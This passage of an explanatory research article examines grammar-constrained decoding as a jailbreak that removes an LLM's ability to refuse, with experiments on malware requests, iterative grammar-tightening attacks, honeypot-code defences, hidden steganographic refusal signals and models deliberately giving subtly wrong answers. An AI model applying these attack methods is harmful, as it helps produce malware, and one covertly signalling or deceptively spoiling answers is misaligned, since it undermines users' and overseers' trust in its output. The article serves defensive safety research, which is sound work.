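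The law applies to all the text the attacker collects, combined. If one reply can safely carry 10 hidden bits, then 10,000 replies can carry only 100 times as many, or 1,000 bits, which is an average of a tenth of a bit per reply. A model that signals refusal the same way in every reply would exceed that limit, so a hidden signal is most useful against an attacker who makes only a few requests.

### Who picks the tokens

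Both ways of reaching the ceiling replace the random draw of a token with a choice that depends on a secret. But the sampler, the software that draws the tokens, makes that choice, and the model can't discard a block and have the sampler draw another.

A provider that runs the sampler could build Hopper and colleagues' construction into it. But the provider would need a way to identify which requests call for a signal, and with that it could block the answer instead. A hidden signal would mainly help someone other than the provider, such as a security company that later finds the program on a victim's computer.

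An attacker who runs the sampler controls the randomness, but the model can still influence the outcome by putting nearly all the probability on the token it needs. Suppose eight variable names would normally be equally likely, and the model forces one of them to convey 3 bits. The name looks ordinary to someone who sees only one output. But an attacker who runs the same prompt ten times and gets the same name each time has strong evidence that the choice was forced, since unforced choices would all match in only about one in 134 million sets of ten runs. An attacker who can see the probabilities needs only one run, because nearly all the probability is on one name when it should be spread over eight.

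The model could make the forced name depend on the text before it, so that the name varies from run to run. Repeated runs would then reveal less, but anyone who can inspect the probabilities would still see the spike. The attacker can also switch to greedy decoding, which removes all the randomness that could hide the signal.

The attacker can also edit the output afterwards. Wartime postal censors crossed out suspicious strings of digits and sometimes deleted harmless sentences at random, in case they held a code. Hopper and colleagues show that a message can survive a censor who can make only limited changes, if the sender repeats each bit often enough. If the censor has at most an even chance of destroying one copy, ten copies reduce the chance of losing the bit to about one in a thousand. They also point out that a censor who replaces the whole text with a fresh sample destroys the message.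 An attacker can come close to this by having another model rewrite the program with new names and a new structure, as long as the program still works.

### Where to keep the key

Simmons's prisoners agreed on a secret key before the warden locked them up. A model and an outside reader would also need a key arranged in advance, and the model would need access to its half. The developer could train that half into the weights, the numbers that make up the model. On a hosted service, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and an attacker can only try to infer the key from outputs. If the developer publishes the weights, every attacker has a copy of the model's half. Extracting it might take skill, but an attacker can watch the model use it without extracting it.

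A language model ordinarily keeps no memory from one call to the next, as Lampson required of a confined program, so it can't keep a counter of how many bits it has sent. Hopper and colleagues give a second version of their construction that needs no counter. It encrypts the message so that the result looks like random bits, then sends those bits using labels that everyone knows.

This second version also works with public-key encryption, in which one key locks a message and a different, private key unlocks it. The published weights would contain only the locking key, so they would no longer expose the secret. The attacker could read off the labels but would see only random-looking bits, which the provider could unlock. However, public-key encryption is secure only if the sender mixes in fresh random numbers. Otherwise, the attacker can encrypt "refuse" with the published key and see if the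 result matches. This brings back the sampler problem, because the model would have to get its random numbers from a sampler that the attacker runs. The model would also have to perform the encryption correctly inside its own computation.

### When an authority demands the keys

In *Anamorphic Encryption* (2022), Persiano, Phan and Yung assume an authority that can go further than Simmons's warden by ordering people to surrender their keys. In their first setting, the receiver creates an ordinary key pair and an additional secret key, and shares the additional key with the sender. Each encrypted message then contains a harmless text, which the surrendered key reveals, and a second text that only the additional key reveals. The authority sees a normal key pair and a message that decrypts properly, so it has no evidence that another key exists.

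This could protect an outside reader, such as a provider that a hostile government orders to hand over its decoding keys. It does much less for a model with published weights. A person can hand over one key and hide another, but the weights contain every key the model uses, so the attacker has every key too.

The second setting is closer to an attacker's grammar because the authority dictates the message itself, such as "I am being treated well", and the sender must encrypt exactly that. Encryption uses random numbers, and with some methods the sender can choose them so that the same encrypted text decrypts to a different message with another receiver's key. The sender and that receiver don't need to have shared a secret beforehand. However, an attacker who runs the sampler can stop the sender from choosing the random numbers. Encrypted text also has to be normal in that kind of output. A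 Python program may contain a long random-looking string, but the attacker would probably ask what it is for.

### An undetectable signal leaves the harmful answer intact

All of these methods imitate the cover distribution, which can consist largely of harmful answers when the request is harmful and a grammar constrains the output. Suppose the attacker asks for malware, and 60% of the programs the model would write under the grammar work. A perfectly secure signal has to keep that share at 60%, so the attacker gets working malware as often as before, even though the outside reader learns that the model objected.

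If the model inserts a signal and also makes sure that the program never works, the attacker can detect this by running the model's programs. Of the unsignalled programs, 40% would fail anyway, so each failure multiplies by 2.5 the odds that the model is deliberately withholding working malware, and ten failures in a row multiply them by about 9,500. The model can withhold malware without being detected only if its ordinary answers to such requests are already useless.

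## Theory: spoiling the answer instead of sending a signal

A model that cannot signal refusal may still be able to withhold what the attacker wants. A spoiled answer fits the output grammar but lacks the harmful content, like a recipe with the wrong temperature or a program that does nothing dangerous. Spoiling an answer requires no secret key or outside reader, only a grammar that permits at least one wrong answer.

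Some models already spoil answers even when they are free to refuse. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that several frontier models answered harmful requests with text that sounded dangerous but contained subtle errors. They found no clear cause for this behavior, though more capable models were better at it. Leaving aside whether developers should accept such deception, how much information could it keep from an attacker who controls the grammar?

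### What the attacker has to leave open

Suppose the attacker needs the temperature for a chemical reaction and knows only that it is a whole number between 1 and 1,024 degrees. The grammar has to permit all 1,024 values, because removing any of them might remove the right one. This leaves the model 10 free bits, and 1,023 of the permitted outputs are wrong. The attacker couldn't exclude all the wrong answers without already knowing the right one. In general, an attacker who is unsure which of $N$ answers is right needs a grammar with at least $N$ outputs, or $\log_2 N$ free bits.

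An attacker who already knows most of the content is in a better position. If they know that the temperature is either 180 or 220 degrees, they can restrict the model to those two answers, which leaves it one bit of freedom. If they have a nearly complete program, they can write the known parts into the grammar and leave a gap for the rest. This knowledge also helps them recognise a bad answer.

The argument doesn't apply to an attacker who needs only fluent harmful text, such as a threatening letter or a hundred fake reviews. The attacker isn't seeking an unknown fact that the model could get wrong, and propaganda can work even if it is full of errors. If the grammar permits ordinary prose, the model could write something harmless, but the attacker would notice as soon as they read it.

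Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a way to measure what an attacker gains. If the attacker gives the right answer a probability of $p_0$ before asking and $p_1$ afterwards, the gain is

$$p_1 \log_2 \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

in bits. On a question with four equally likely options, an attacker who goes from 25% to 90% gains about 1.7 bits, out of a possible 2. If a spoiled answer lowers the probability from 25% to 1%, the result is about −0.05 bits. The measure counts only belief in the right answer, because a provider has no reason to worry about an attacker who becomes certain of a wrong one.

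### A yes/no answer with errors in it

The attacker from the earlier example who asks whether a poison recipe would work, and permits only "yes" or "no", leaves the model one way to be wrong. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer with probability $p$, whichever answer is right. Information theorists call this a binary symmetric channel, and MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, uses it to introduce the whole subject. Its capacity is

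$$C = 1 - h(p), \quad \text{where} \quad h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The function $h$ is the entropy of a choice between two outcomes with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. Here it measures how uncertain the attacker remains about whether an error has occurred.

| Wrong answers | Bits per answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.92 |
| 11% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1 |

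A model that is wrong 11% of the time gives half as much information in its answers as one that is always right. At 50%, the answers contain no information. Above 50%, the information increases again, because an attacker who knows that the model is usually wrong can reverse its answers, so a model that is always wrong is as useful to the attacker as one that is always right.

The attacker has to discover the reversal, perhaps by asking harmful questions whose answers they already know. Until then, a model that is always wrong gives them only false beliefs, and they gain nothing by Glukhov and colleagues' measure. But this is a poor defence because it fails as soon as the attacker understands it. To withhold everything from an attacker who knows how it behaves, the model must give answers that don't depend on the truth. It could answer at random, but the attacker may control the sampler. Answering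 "no" to every harmful question also conveys nothing, and it works even under greedy decoding.

With more options, a wrong answer reveals less. If the right answer is one of eight categories and the model always picks a wrong one at random, each reply rules out one category, which is worth 0.19 bits. But an attacker who keeps asking will see all seven wrong categories after about 18 queries on average, and the missing one is the answer. The model does better to choose at random from all eight, even though it will then be right one time in eight. A fixed rule, such as always naming the category listed after the right one, is much worse, because an attacker who works out the rule recovers all 3 bits.

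### Asking the same question again

If each answer has an independent 11% chance of being wrong, the attacker can ask three times and take the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three answers are:

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3 \times 0.0121 \times 0.89 + 0.0013 \approx 0.034$$

Making three queries instead of one cuts the error rate from 11% to 3.4%, and making five cuts it to 1.1%. MacKay calculates that, starting from 10%, about 60 repetitions reduce the error rate to one in $10^{15}$, roughly what a disk drive needs. A higher starting error rate requires more queries. At 45%, the attacker needs roughly 330 to reach 3.4%, and at 50% no number is enough.

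The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the model gives the same wrong temperature every time, a thousand queries produce a thousand votes for it. Nor does the repetition look suspicious, because an honest model would also give the same temperature every time. (The forced variable name in the previous section gave itself away because an ordinary choice would have varied.)

An attacker can reword the question, however, or ask for the temperature in Fahrenheit, or ask what would happen at 20 degrees less. The model then has to keep its false answers consistent, and it may have no memory of what it wrote before. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Covert Deception Attacks* (Vaugrante) reports fine-tuning models to deceive users on chosen topics. Tests of whether the deception held up over several turns gave mixed results. The attacker can also consult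 a different model, which would probably make different errors.

Even if a model gives real answers only occasionally, the information an attacker gains can also add up. Glukhov and colleagues analyse a filter that passes on the model's real answer with probability $t$ and otherwise returns an empty string. If a real answer could give the attacker 2 bits and the provider wants to limit the expected gain to 0.1 bits per query, $t$ has to be 5%. The limit for $k$ independent queries is $k$ times as high, so after 20 queries it reaches 2 bits, the same as for one unfiltered answer. Honest users who ask about the same subject lose 95% of the value of the model's answers. A model that spoils only some of its answers faces a similar trade-off, though a spoiled answer, unlike an empty string, misleads the attacker.

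Some attackers can avoid spoiled answers by never asking the harmful question. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes how someone could assemble ransomware from individually harmless functions requested in separate conversations. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* tested the same idea on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry. A small model broke each question into innocent-looking parts, put these to a larger model behind a safety filter, and combined the replies. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, the gain on the biology questions averaged 0.95 on the measure above, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak called PAIR. A model has no reason to spoil an answer that looks harmless, and it would be useless if it spoiled all such answers.

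### Checking the answer

An attacker who can run the programs they asked for needs only one that works, not a majority. When checking is this easy, the model has to spoil every answer.

If an answer has only 16 possible values and the attacker can easily test each one, they can try all 16 without a model. Asking the model saves real effort only when there are too many possible values to try, as with a program or a long password, and a grammar that permits that many values also permits many wrong ones. An attacker who can easily check answers therefore still has to leave the model free bits, but the model can't rely on fooling them.

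Testing a poison or a bomb is expensive and dangerous, and judging the instructions by reading them takes expertise. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided these problems by using questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, then applied eight jailbreaks and compared the answers with those of the original models. All the jailbreaks they tested overcame the refusals on mathematics. Some reduced accuracy by up to 92%, but a method that fills the prompt with examples of compliance reduced it very little. An attacker who gets past a refusal therefore can't assume that the answer is right.

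Those errors were a side effect of the attacks, and the worst losses came from methods that rewrote the question. An output grammar doesn't change the question, so it may cause fewer accidental errors. That would make a deliberately spoiled answer stand out more, if the attacker can recognise one.

Using a second model as the judge may not help. In Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, the spoiled answers fooled every monitor that looked only at the output, but simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations detected them reliably. An attacker who runs the model on their own machine could build such a classifier and discard whatever it flags, though this would help only if some of the remaining answers were genuine.

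### Excluding fixed refusals from the grammar

So far the grammar has stayed the same while the attacker asked questions. Now suppose the attacker can make it stricter, and the model always responds to a harmful request with one of the same hundred harmless programs. Can the attacker write a grammar that permits everything the old one did except those hundred programs?

They always can. A finite-state machine can recognise any finite list of strings, and removing a finite-state language from a context-free one always leaves a context-free language. To see why, imagine the parser and the machine reading the same string side by side. The new rule accepts the string only if the parser accepts it and the machine hasn't recognised it as one of the hundred. The parser already uses a stack to track nesting, and the machine adds only a fixed number of states, so one parser can do both jobs.

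The attacker doesn't have to list whole programs. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) studies filters that providers place on a model's output. It points out that an exact filter exists if a finite-state machine can recognise the forbidden phrases. This filter blocks every output that contains one of them, passes all the others and takes one step per character. An attacker's grammar is also a filter, with the opposite purpose, so the attacker can ban every program that contains `pass` or a comment in the same way.

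The attacker can't always subtract a pattern that involves unlimited nesting, because removing one context-free language from another can leave a language that no context-free grammar describes. This is rarely an obstacle, since most recognisable refusals are short.

### Why no grammar separates harmful programs from harmless ones

Ideally, the attacker would use a grammar that permits only working malware. Whether a program is malware depends on what it does when it runs, and two programs that look completely different can do the same thing. Henry Rice proved in the 1950s that no algorithm can decide such a property for all programs, unless every program has it or none does.

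No algorithm can always tell whether a program is harmful. For any program E, we can write a second program that silently runs E and then, if E finishes, encrypts the user's files. The second program is harmful exactly when E finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program is harmful could therefore also tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

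An algorithm can always decide whether a context-free grammar permits a given string, but no algorithm can decide whether any given program is harmful. So neither a context-free grammar nor any other set of rules that software can apply can permit exactly the harmful programs. Amer and colleagues also prove that if no algorithm decides a property, every filter for it misjudges infinitely many strings. An attacker's grammar must therefore permit infinitely many harmless programs, exclude infinitely many harmful ones, or both. Restricting the format of programs doesn't help the attacker unless it also limits what the programs can compute.

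This protects a model less than it might seem, because an attacker doesn't need a perfect grammar. One that excludes nearly all malware is enough if everything it still permits is harmful. For example, the grammar could require every program to begin with a line that deletes the user's files, so that the model couldn't write anything harmless. But the attacker would have to write that line themselves. The model is protected mainly by what the attacker doesn't know, and because of Rice's theorem, rules about form can't in general make up for that ignorance.

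The theorem also assumes that programs can be arbitrarily long and run forever. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real models and computers, whose outputs and memory are limited. There are only finitely many programs up to any fixed length, so a perfect rule for them exists in principle. However, Amer and colleagues show that no single algorithm can produce that rule for every length. If a program is sure to finish within a known number of steps, running it settles whether it is harmful. An attacker can run the program once the model has written it, but a grammar has to decide which tokens to allow while the program is still incomplete.

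### Why variety helps, and when it cannot

An attacker can remove a fixed harmless program with one edit. Removing varied harmless code is harder because it uses the same loops, functions and file operations as malware. A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose that, under the original grammar, 95% of a model's answers to a harmful request are harmless and 5% are harmful, and that the software discards any answer the new grammar forbids. (Masking token by token would give different figures.) Then

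$$\frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmless}} \text{ after} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmless}} \text{ before} \times \frac{\text{share of harmful answers that survive}}{\text{share of harmless answers that survive}}$$

If every harmless answer is `pass`, an attacker who bans `pass` raises the harmful share of answers from 5% to 100%. If the harmless answers are spread evenly over a hundred forms that malware doesn't need, banning ten of them raises the harmful share only to 5.5%. A ban can even lower the harmful share: forbidding a construct that appears in 30% of the harmless answers and 90% of the harmful ones cuts it to 0.7%. Because variety limits what an attacker can gain from a ban, it makes sense to train a model to write the varied honeypot code described earlier. When Zhang and colleagues tried ten rounds of tightening against such a model, the attack gained little.

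A cleverer attacker could require something that malware needs and harmless code usually lacks, instead of banning something else. For instance, a grammar can require a program to open a network connection and encrypt a file, which rules out harmless code on an unrelated subject. The model would then have to write a harmless program that contains the required parts, such as a backup tool that encrypts its own test file. It could also place the required lines in a branch that never runs, for example after `if n * n < 0:`, where `n` is a whole number. The attacker can ban that particular condition, but by Rice's theorem no grammar can recognise every condition that is never true. A model trained only on unrelated harmless code may not have learned to write such programs.

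None of this helps when the grammar permits only a few outputs. A yes/no field has only one wrong answer, so the model can't vary how it is wrong, and an attacker can combine a handful of such answers with what they already know. The model can still withhold information by answering without regard to the truth. But if the grammar only lets the model choose among eight finished threatening letters supplied by the attacker, every permitted output is harmful, and the model can spoil only the choice.

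## Experiments on models that cannot write a refusal

A model restricted to Python's grammar can still avoid writing malware in many ways, such as refusing in a comment or writing an empty program, a sorting routine or malware that doesn't work. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on 502 requests for malicious programs and measured how often the models wrote the harmful code anyway.

### Ten models under a Python grammar

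The researchers ran five of the models on their own machines: Meta's LLaMA3-8B and four versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They used hosted services for the other five: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, and two models from the Chinese company MiniMax. The requests came from two public collections, RMCBench (182 requests) and MalwareBench (320). Each model received every request with and without an off-the-shelf Python grammar, and the researchers averaged the results of three runs.

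Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged each output in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of requests that yield an output it judged harmful, even if the output carries out only part of the request. The malicious rate is stricter and counts only code that does what was requested.

| Models | Attack success, no grammar | Attack success, Python grammar | Malicious rate, no grammar | Malicious rate, Python grammar |
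|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five local | 54.9% | 81.8% | 36.6% | 54.6% |
| Five hosted | 22.0% | 67.4% | 11.0% | 36.6% |

The hosted models were much safer without the grammar, and the grammar removed most of that advantage. The effect varied widely between models. On RMCBench, attack success rose from 20.3% to 85.5% for MiniMax-M2.7 but only from 60.3% to 63.4% for LLaMA3-8B, which already complied with most requests. Grammars for C++ and Java also worked on the two Qwen models they were tested on.

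The study compared the grammar, which leaves the request unchanged, with six other jailbreaks, most of which disguise or reword it. On the local models, only one of the six raised both averages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the others make the model worse at programming, so it writes poor malware even when it complies.

None of the ten models came from Anthropic or Google, and all predate the models of late 2026. The percentages can't be assumed to hold for current systems, whose developers may have trained them on this attack since the study appeared in June 2026. Masking works the same way on a newer model, but it isn't known what that model writes when the mask removes its first choice.

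### GPT-5 and the program that does nothing

The attack succeeded 50% to 56% of the time against GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, less often than against the other hosted models, partly because these two often answered with `pass`, a statement that does nothing. This is a refusal in the sense that the model withholds the malware by using a string the grammar permits. An attacker would probably understand it, but someone who saw only the output would see a program that does nothing, with no stated reason.

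The researchers then used a grammar without `pass`:

| RMCBench | No grammar | Python grammar | Python grammar without `pass` |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, attack success | 32.1% | 55.5% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5, malicious rate | 26.0% | 44.0% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, attack success | 27.8% | 53.5% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, malicious rate | 26.9% | 39.6% | 44.6% |

Removing one word from the grammar raised the attack success rate on GPT-5 by about 15 percentage points, but nearly 30% of the requests still produced nothing that the judge considered harmful. For those requests, GPT-5 could have written a comment, another kind of empty program, unrelated code or a failed attempt at malware. Some of these would be much easier for an attacker to remove than others, but the attack success rate does not distinguish between them.

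### Training a second choice

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues added a third kind of answer, the honeypot code described earlier, and trained models on this order of preference:

1. a refusal in words
2. harmless code unrelated to the request
3. harmful code

The order matters because a model has no direct information that a grammar is in force, and with this ranking it doesn't need any. If the model can write words, it refuses and gives the user an explanation. If the mask removes the refusal, the second choice becomes the highest-ranked option left.

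To teach the ranking, the researchers used direct preference optimisation, a common training method that works on pairs of answers to the same prompt. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a worse answer $y^-$, training reduces the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

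Here $P_\theta$ is the model in training, $P_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the worse one, compared with the frozen copy.

A small invented example shows why the pairs have to include harmless code. Suppose a model answers a request for malware in one of three ways, and the software discards every answer that isn't code:

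| | Refusal | Harmless code | Harmful code | Harmful share once only code is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 1% | 29% | 97% |
| After training on refusals | 97% | 0.1% | 2.9% | 97% |
| After training on all three | 97% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 3% |

Both kinds of training look equally good when the model can refuse in words. If the grammar prevents this, the result depends only on the ratio of harmful to harmless code, which the refusal training in the example did not change.

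For the real training, the researchers took 744 harmful coding requests from a public safety dataset and had a model expand them to 2,000. They matched each request with a refusal, a harmful program that the target model had written while a grammar constrained its output, and five programs drawn at random from a large collection of ordinary code. They ranked each of the five below the refusal in one pair and above the harmful program in another, which made 20,000 pairs in total. They also trained the models on 40,000 ordinary programming tasks to preserve their skills.

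They applied the method to three models, and for comparison trained a second copy of each with refusals as the only preferred answer. (A label such as 7B gives the model's size, here 7 billion parameters.) These are the attack success rates, averaged over both sets of requests:

| Model | Output | Original | Trained on refusals only | Trained with honeypot code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Free | 28.4% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
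| | Python grammar | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Free | 71.9% | 34.3% | 22.6% |
| | Python grammar | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Free | 54.5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| | Python grammar | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B behaves much like the invented example. Training on refusals made it look safe in conversation but barely reduced harm under the grammar. On the other two models, the same training also reduced harm under the grammar considerably, though much less than honeypot training did. This is probably because the training pairs used harmful code as the worse answer, which directly lowered the probability of malware and may have shifted some of that probability to harmless programs.

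Oddly, after honeypot training, an attacker would succeed against Qwen2.5-7B four times as often without the grammar as with it (last column). The defence had made code the safer format, so a sensible attacker would stop using the grammar.

Honeypot code withholds the malware without telling anyone why. A security company that later found the program would see an ordinary sorting routine. The provider could notice that a request for ransomware had received a sorting routine, but only by reading the request, which would be suspicious on its own. The attacker will notice at once that the code has nothing to do with the request. So will an honest user whose request the model has mistaken for a harmful one, and that user gets no explanation when a grammar constrains the output.

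### Ten rounds against a trained model

An attacker who receives harmless code, such as a sorting routine, can revise the grammar and try again. Zhang and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the attacker. In each of ten rounds, it read the trained model's latest answer and proposed a tighter grammar meant to exclude that kind of code, and the trained model answered the same request again. The judge assessed the answer from the final round.

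| Model | Requests | Attack success, standard grammar | Attack success, after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | RMCBench | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| | MalwareBench | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMCBench | 7.9% | 12.6% |
| | MalwareBench | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B | RMCBench | 6.0% | 10.8% |
| | MalwareBench | 9.7% | 8.8% |

This result is far better than GPT-5's, where a single edit made a 15-point difference, and it fits the argument that varied harmless code is hard to exclude. The malicious rate after ten rounds was at most 7.3%. In earlier tests on two of the models, attacks also tended to succeed less often as the number of harmless programs per request rose from one to ten.

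However, the test counts only the answer from the last round, while a real attacker would keep a useful program from any round. If each of ten rounds had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed 65% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that resists one grammar on a given request is likely to resist the next, but it could still be well above 12.6%.

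The test also does not separate the effect of honeypot training from the damage that a tight grammar does to any program. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) measured that damage on harmless tasks. Models wrote configuration files in TOML while one feature at a time was removed from the grammar. Banning comments had no effect, but banning the optional space before an equals sign cut the share of files that Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B got exactly right from 62.5% to 1.9%. The model still favored the banned space, produced text it would otherwise rarely write, and in nearly all cases ran out of time or tokens.

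Some forms of refusal are therefore much easier than others for an attacker to exclude without damaging the malware. Banning comments does no damage, but a grammar that bans the loops and spacing of ordinary code to block honeypot programs could ruin the malware too. Testing models without honeypot training on the same ten grammars would show how much of the protection came from the training and how much from the grammars.

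### The price in ordinary programming

The researchers tested the trained models on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of short programming tasks. The averages below are the shares of tasks that a model solved at the first attempt:

| Model | Original | Trained on refusals only | Trained with honeypot code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 68.6% | 65.4% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 44.9% | 51.5% |
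| LLaMA3-8B | 53.7% | 45.2% | 46.9% |

LLaMA3-8B lost nearly seven points, which a developer would notice. But it lost more when trained on refusals alone, so the honeypot code probably did not cause the drop. Qwen2.5-7B improved, most likely because of the 40,000 extra programming tasks.

None of the requests in these tests look dangerous. A stricter test would use legitimate requests that resemble attacks, such as a network scanner for a company's own computers, and count how often the model answers with unrelated code. That mistake would be worse under a grammar than in conversation, because a program that runs without errors may go into use before anyone notices that it does the wrong thing.

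### What the judge can see

All of these success rates rely on the judgments of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which read the code but did not run it; nobody else ran it either. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with the judge on harm in 87% of cases and on whether the code fulfilled the request in 85%. Errors at that rate could not produce a fall from 83.1% to 5.6% unless the judge made very different errors on the two models. They do make small differences uncertain, such as the one between 7.9% and 12.6%. The agreement rates also don't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient.

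AI models that judge code by reading it may be lenient about code that doesn't work. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) examined two models that, for unknown reasons, had begun to write mostly invalid Python, often with an extra closing bracket. A large Qwen model that judged the answers by reading them approved 60.6% of one model's invalid programs, compared with 83.4% of that model's valid ones. None of the invalid programs from any model in the study passed a test when run.

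A grammar prevents that fault, but valid programs can also fail. When Fetanat counted only valid programs and allowed 128 attempts per problem, the judge approved at least one answer for 66.5% of the problems, but only 28.3% had an answer that passed the tests. Part of the gap arises because some tests expect a function name that the question didn't give. The judge, models and tasks differ from those in the malware experiments, so we can't assume the error is the same size there. Still, the malicious rates are better read as the share of programs that look right than as the share that would work on a victim's computer.

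### Unable or unwilling?

When a grammar constrained LLaMA3-8B's output on MalwareBench, its attack success rose from 48.7% to 70.1%, but its malicious rate fell from 34.0% to 27.0%. More of its answers looked harmful, but fewer did what the attacker wanted. The model may have spoiled some answers on purpose, or it may not have been able to write malware that worked.

A model that deliberately spoiled its answer would produce this result, but the same symptoms can also arise by accident. Biagiola and colleagues describe a model that had to count palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions. It began to call a function named `isPalindrome`, which it planned to define later in the program. The software that enforced the rules didn't support calls to functions defined later, so it accepted `is` but blocked the rest of the name. The model then completed the name as `isNaN`, an existing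 function that does something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers, though the model had no reason to sabotage a question about palindromes.

Incomplete rules of this kind lowered the scores of strong models too. Qwen-2.5-32B, the best of the six models in that experiment, solved 82.3% of one set of tasks when it wrote freely and 72.3% under the rules. But a complete grammar for TOML made no difference to the strongest model tested and helped the weakest considerably. Whether a grammar breaks code therefore depends on how well it matches what the model tends to write. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested small models on malicious programming tasks and found that a grammar consistently lowered the share of working programs, most of all for the more capable models.

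The averages from the malware experiments give little sign that models widely sabotaged their code when the grammar stopped them from refusing. Sabotage should have lowered the ratio of the malicious rate to the attack success rate. With and without the grammar, that ratio is two thirds for the local models and about half for the hosted models. It might still have dropped for some models and risen for others, as it did for LLaMA3-8B and GPT-5 on MalwareBench.

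A direct test would give a model harmful and harmless tasks of equal difficulty under the same grammar, then run its programs in isolation. A model that fails only on the harmful tasks is spoiling its answers, whatever the cause. The attacker can run the same comparison to learn how far to trust the model.

### Format can weaken a refusal without blocking it

Masking is the cleanest way to remove a refusal, but a model may become less inclined to refuse before any mask applies. In *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the Python experiments, tracked the probabilities of the first few tokens in Microsoft's phi-3.5-moe as they tightened the format. Asked a harmful question directly, the model refused with a probability near 100%. A JSON format roughly halved that. Under stricter constraints, direct refusals disappeared, but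 the model still gave a high probability to tokens that led to a safe answer. Harmful continuations became the most likely only after further manipulation. This case study covers a single model, but it suggests that a model often still favours a harmless answer after it has lost the ability to refuse outright.

Refusals can also become rarer when no grammar prevents them. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.1-8B as an ordinary chatbot with the same model as an agent, which can operate other software. Given the same harmful requests, the model refused 58% as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. The agent's prompt described the available tools in JSON templates.

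To find the cause, the researchers examined the model's internal activations. Earlier work had found that activations for harmful and harmless requests differ along a particular direction, which is linked to refusal. The researchers used this direction to give each request a refusal score. In the chatbot, a random harmful request outscored a random harmless one 92.7% of the time. That fell to 74.0% with the tool descriptions in the prompt, and recovered to 88.5% when the researchers rewrote the descriptions as plain text. Replacing the words with meaningless ones while keeping the JSON format helped much less, so the format caused more of the drop than the content did. Pan and colleagues think that training on tool use may have taught models to treat such templates as a cue to act.

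They also reversed the effect by subtracting the average change that the JSON format had caused in the model's activations. This raised refusals from 5% to 47.5% and cut harmful tool use from 95% to 45%. A stronger correction mostly produced garbage.

The problem persists in some newer models. On another set of harmful agent tasks, GPT5.4-mini refused 38.6% and Gemini3.1-Flash refused 40.3%. These rates rose to 57.4% and 79.5% when each model first judged the request with the tools described in plain text before moving on to the JSON version. A provider that uses an output grammar could similarly let the model decide whether to refuse before the grammar takes effect, but an attacker running the model on their own machine would skip that step.

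Enforcing a template doesn't always make a model less careful. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents that take customers' orders, both with a JSON template only described in the prompt and with the template enforced. Enforcement did not raise the share of orders that the agents wrongly accepted. For Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered that share from 13.3% to 8.3%. One model made no such errors under the enforced template, so the template must have allowed a response other than acceptance. These errors involved faulty orders rather than requests for malware, but the contrast with the Python experiments suggests that harm comes less from enforcement itself than from enforcing a format with no natural place for a refusal.

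### When the model cannot stop either

A model that has begun a harmful answer might stop partway. To do so, it has to produce an end token, which constrained decoding permits only when the text so far is a complete string in the grammar. A Python grammar permits this after almost any finished statement, but a template with required fields permits it only once the model has filled them all. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* points out that, with such a template, a defence that relies on stopping early can work only by making the rest of the answer worse.

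The researchers tested one defence of this kind, called circuit breakers. It trains a model so that its internal activations change course when they begin to resemble those behind harmful content. They compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, with and without this training, on 50 harmful requests. The first attack below used a grammar written for the purpose, unlike the ordinary Python grammar of the other study, the second used a manipulated prompt, and the third used both:

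| Attack | Without circuit breakers | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar only | 84% | 32% |
| Prompt only | 82% | 6% |
| Both | 94% | 78% |

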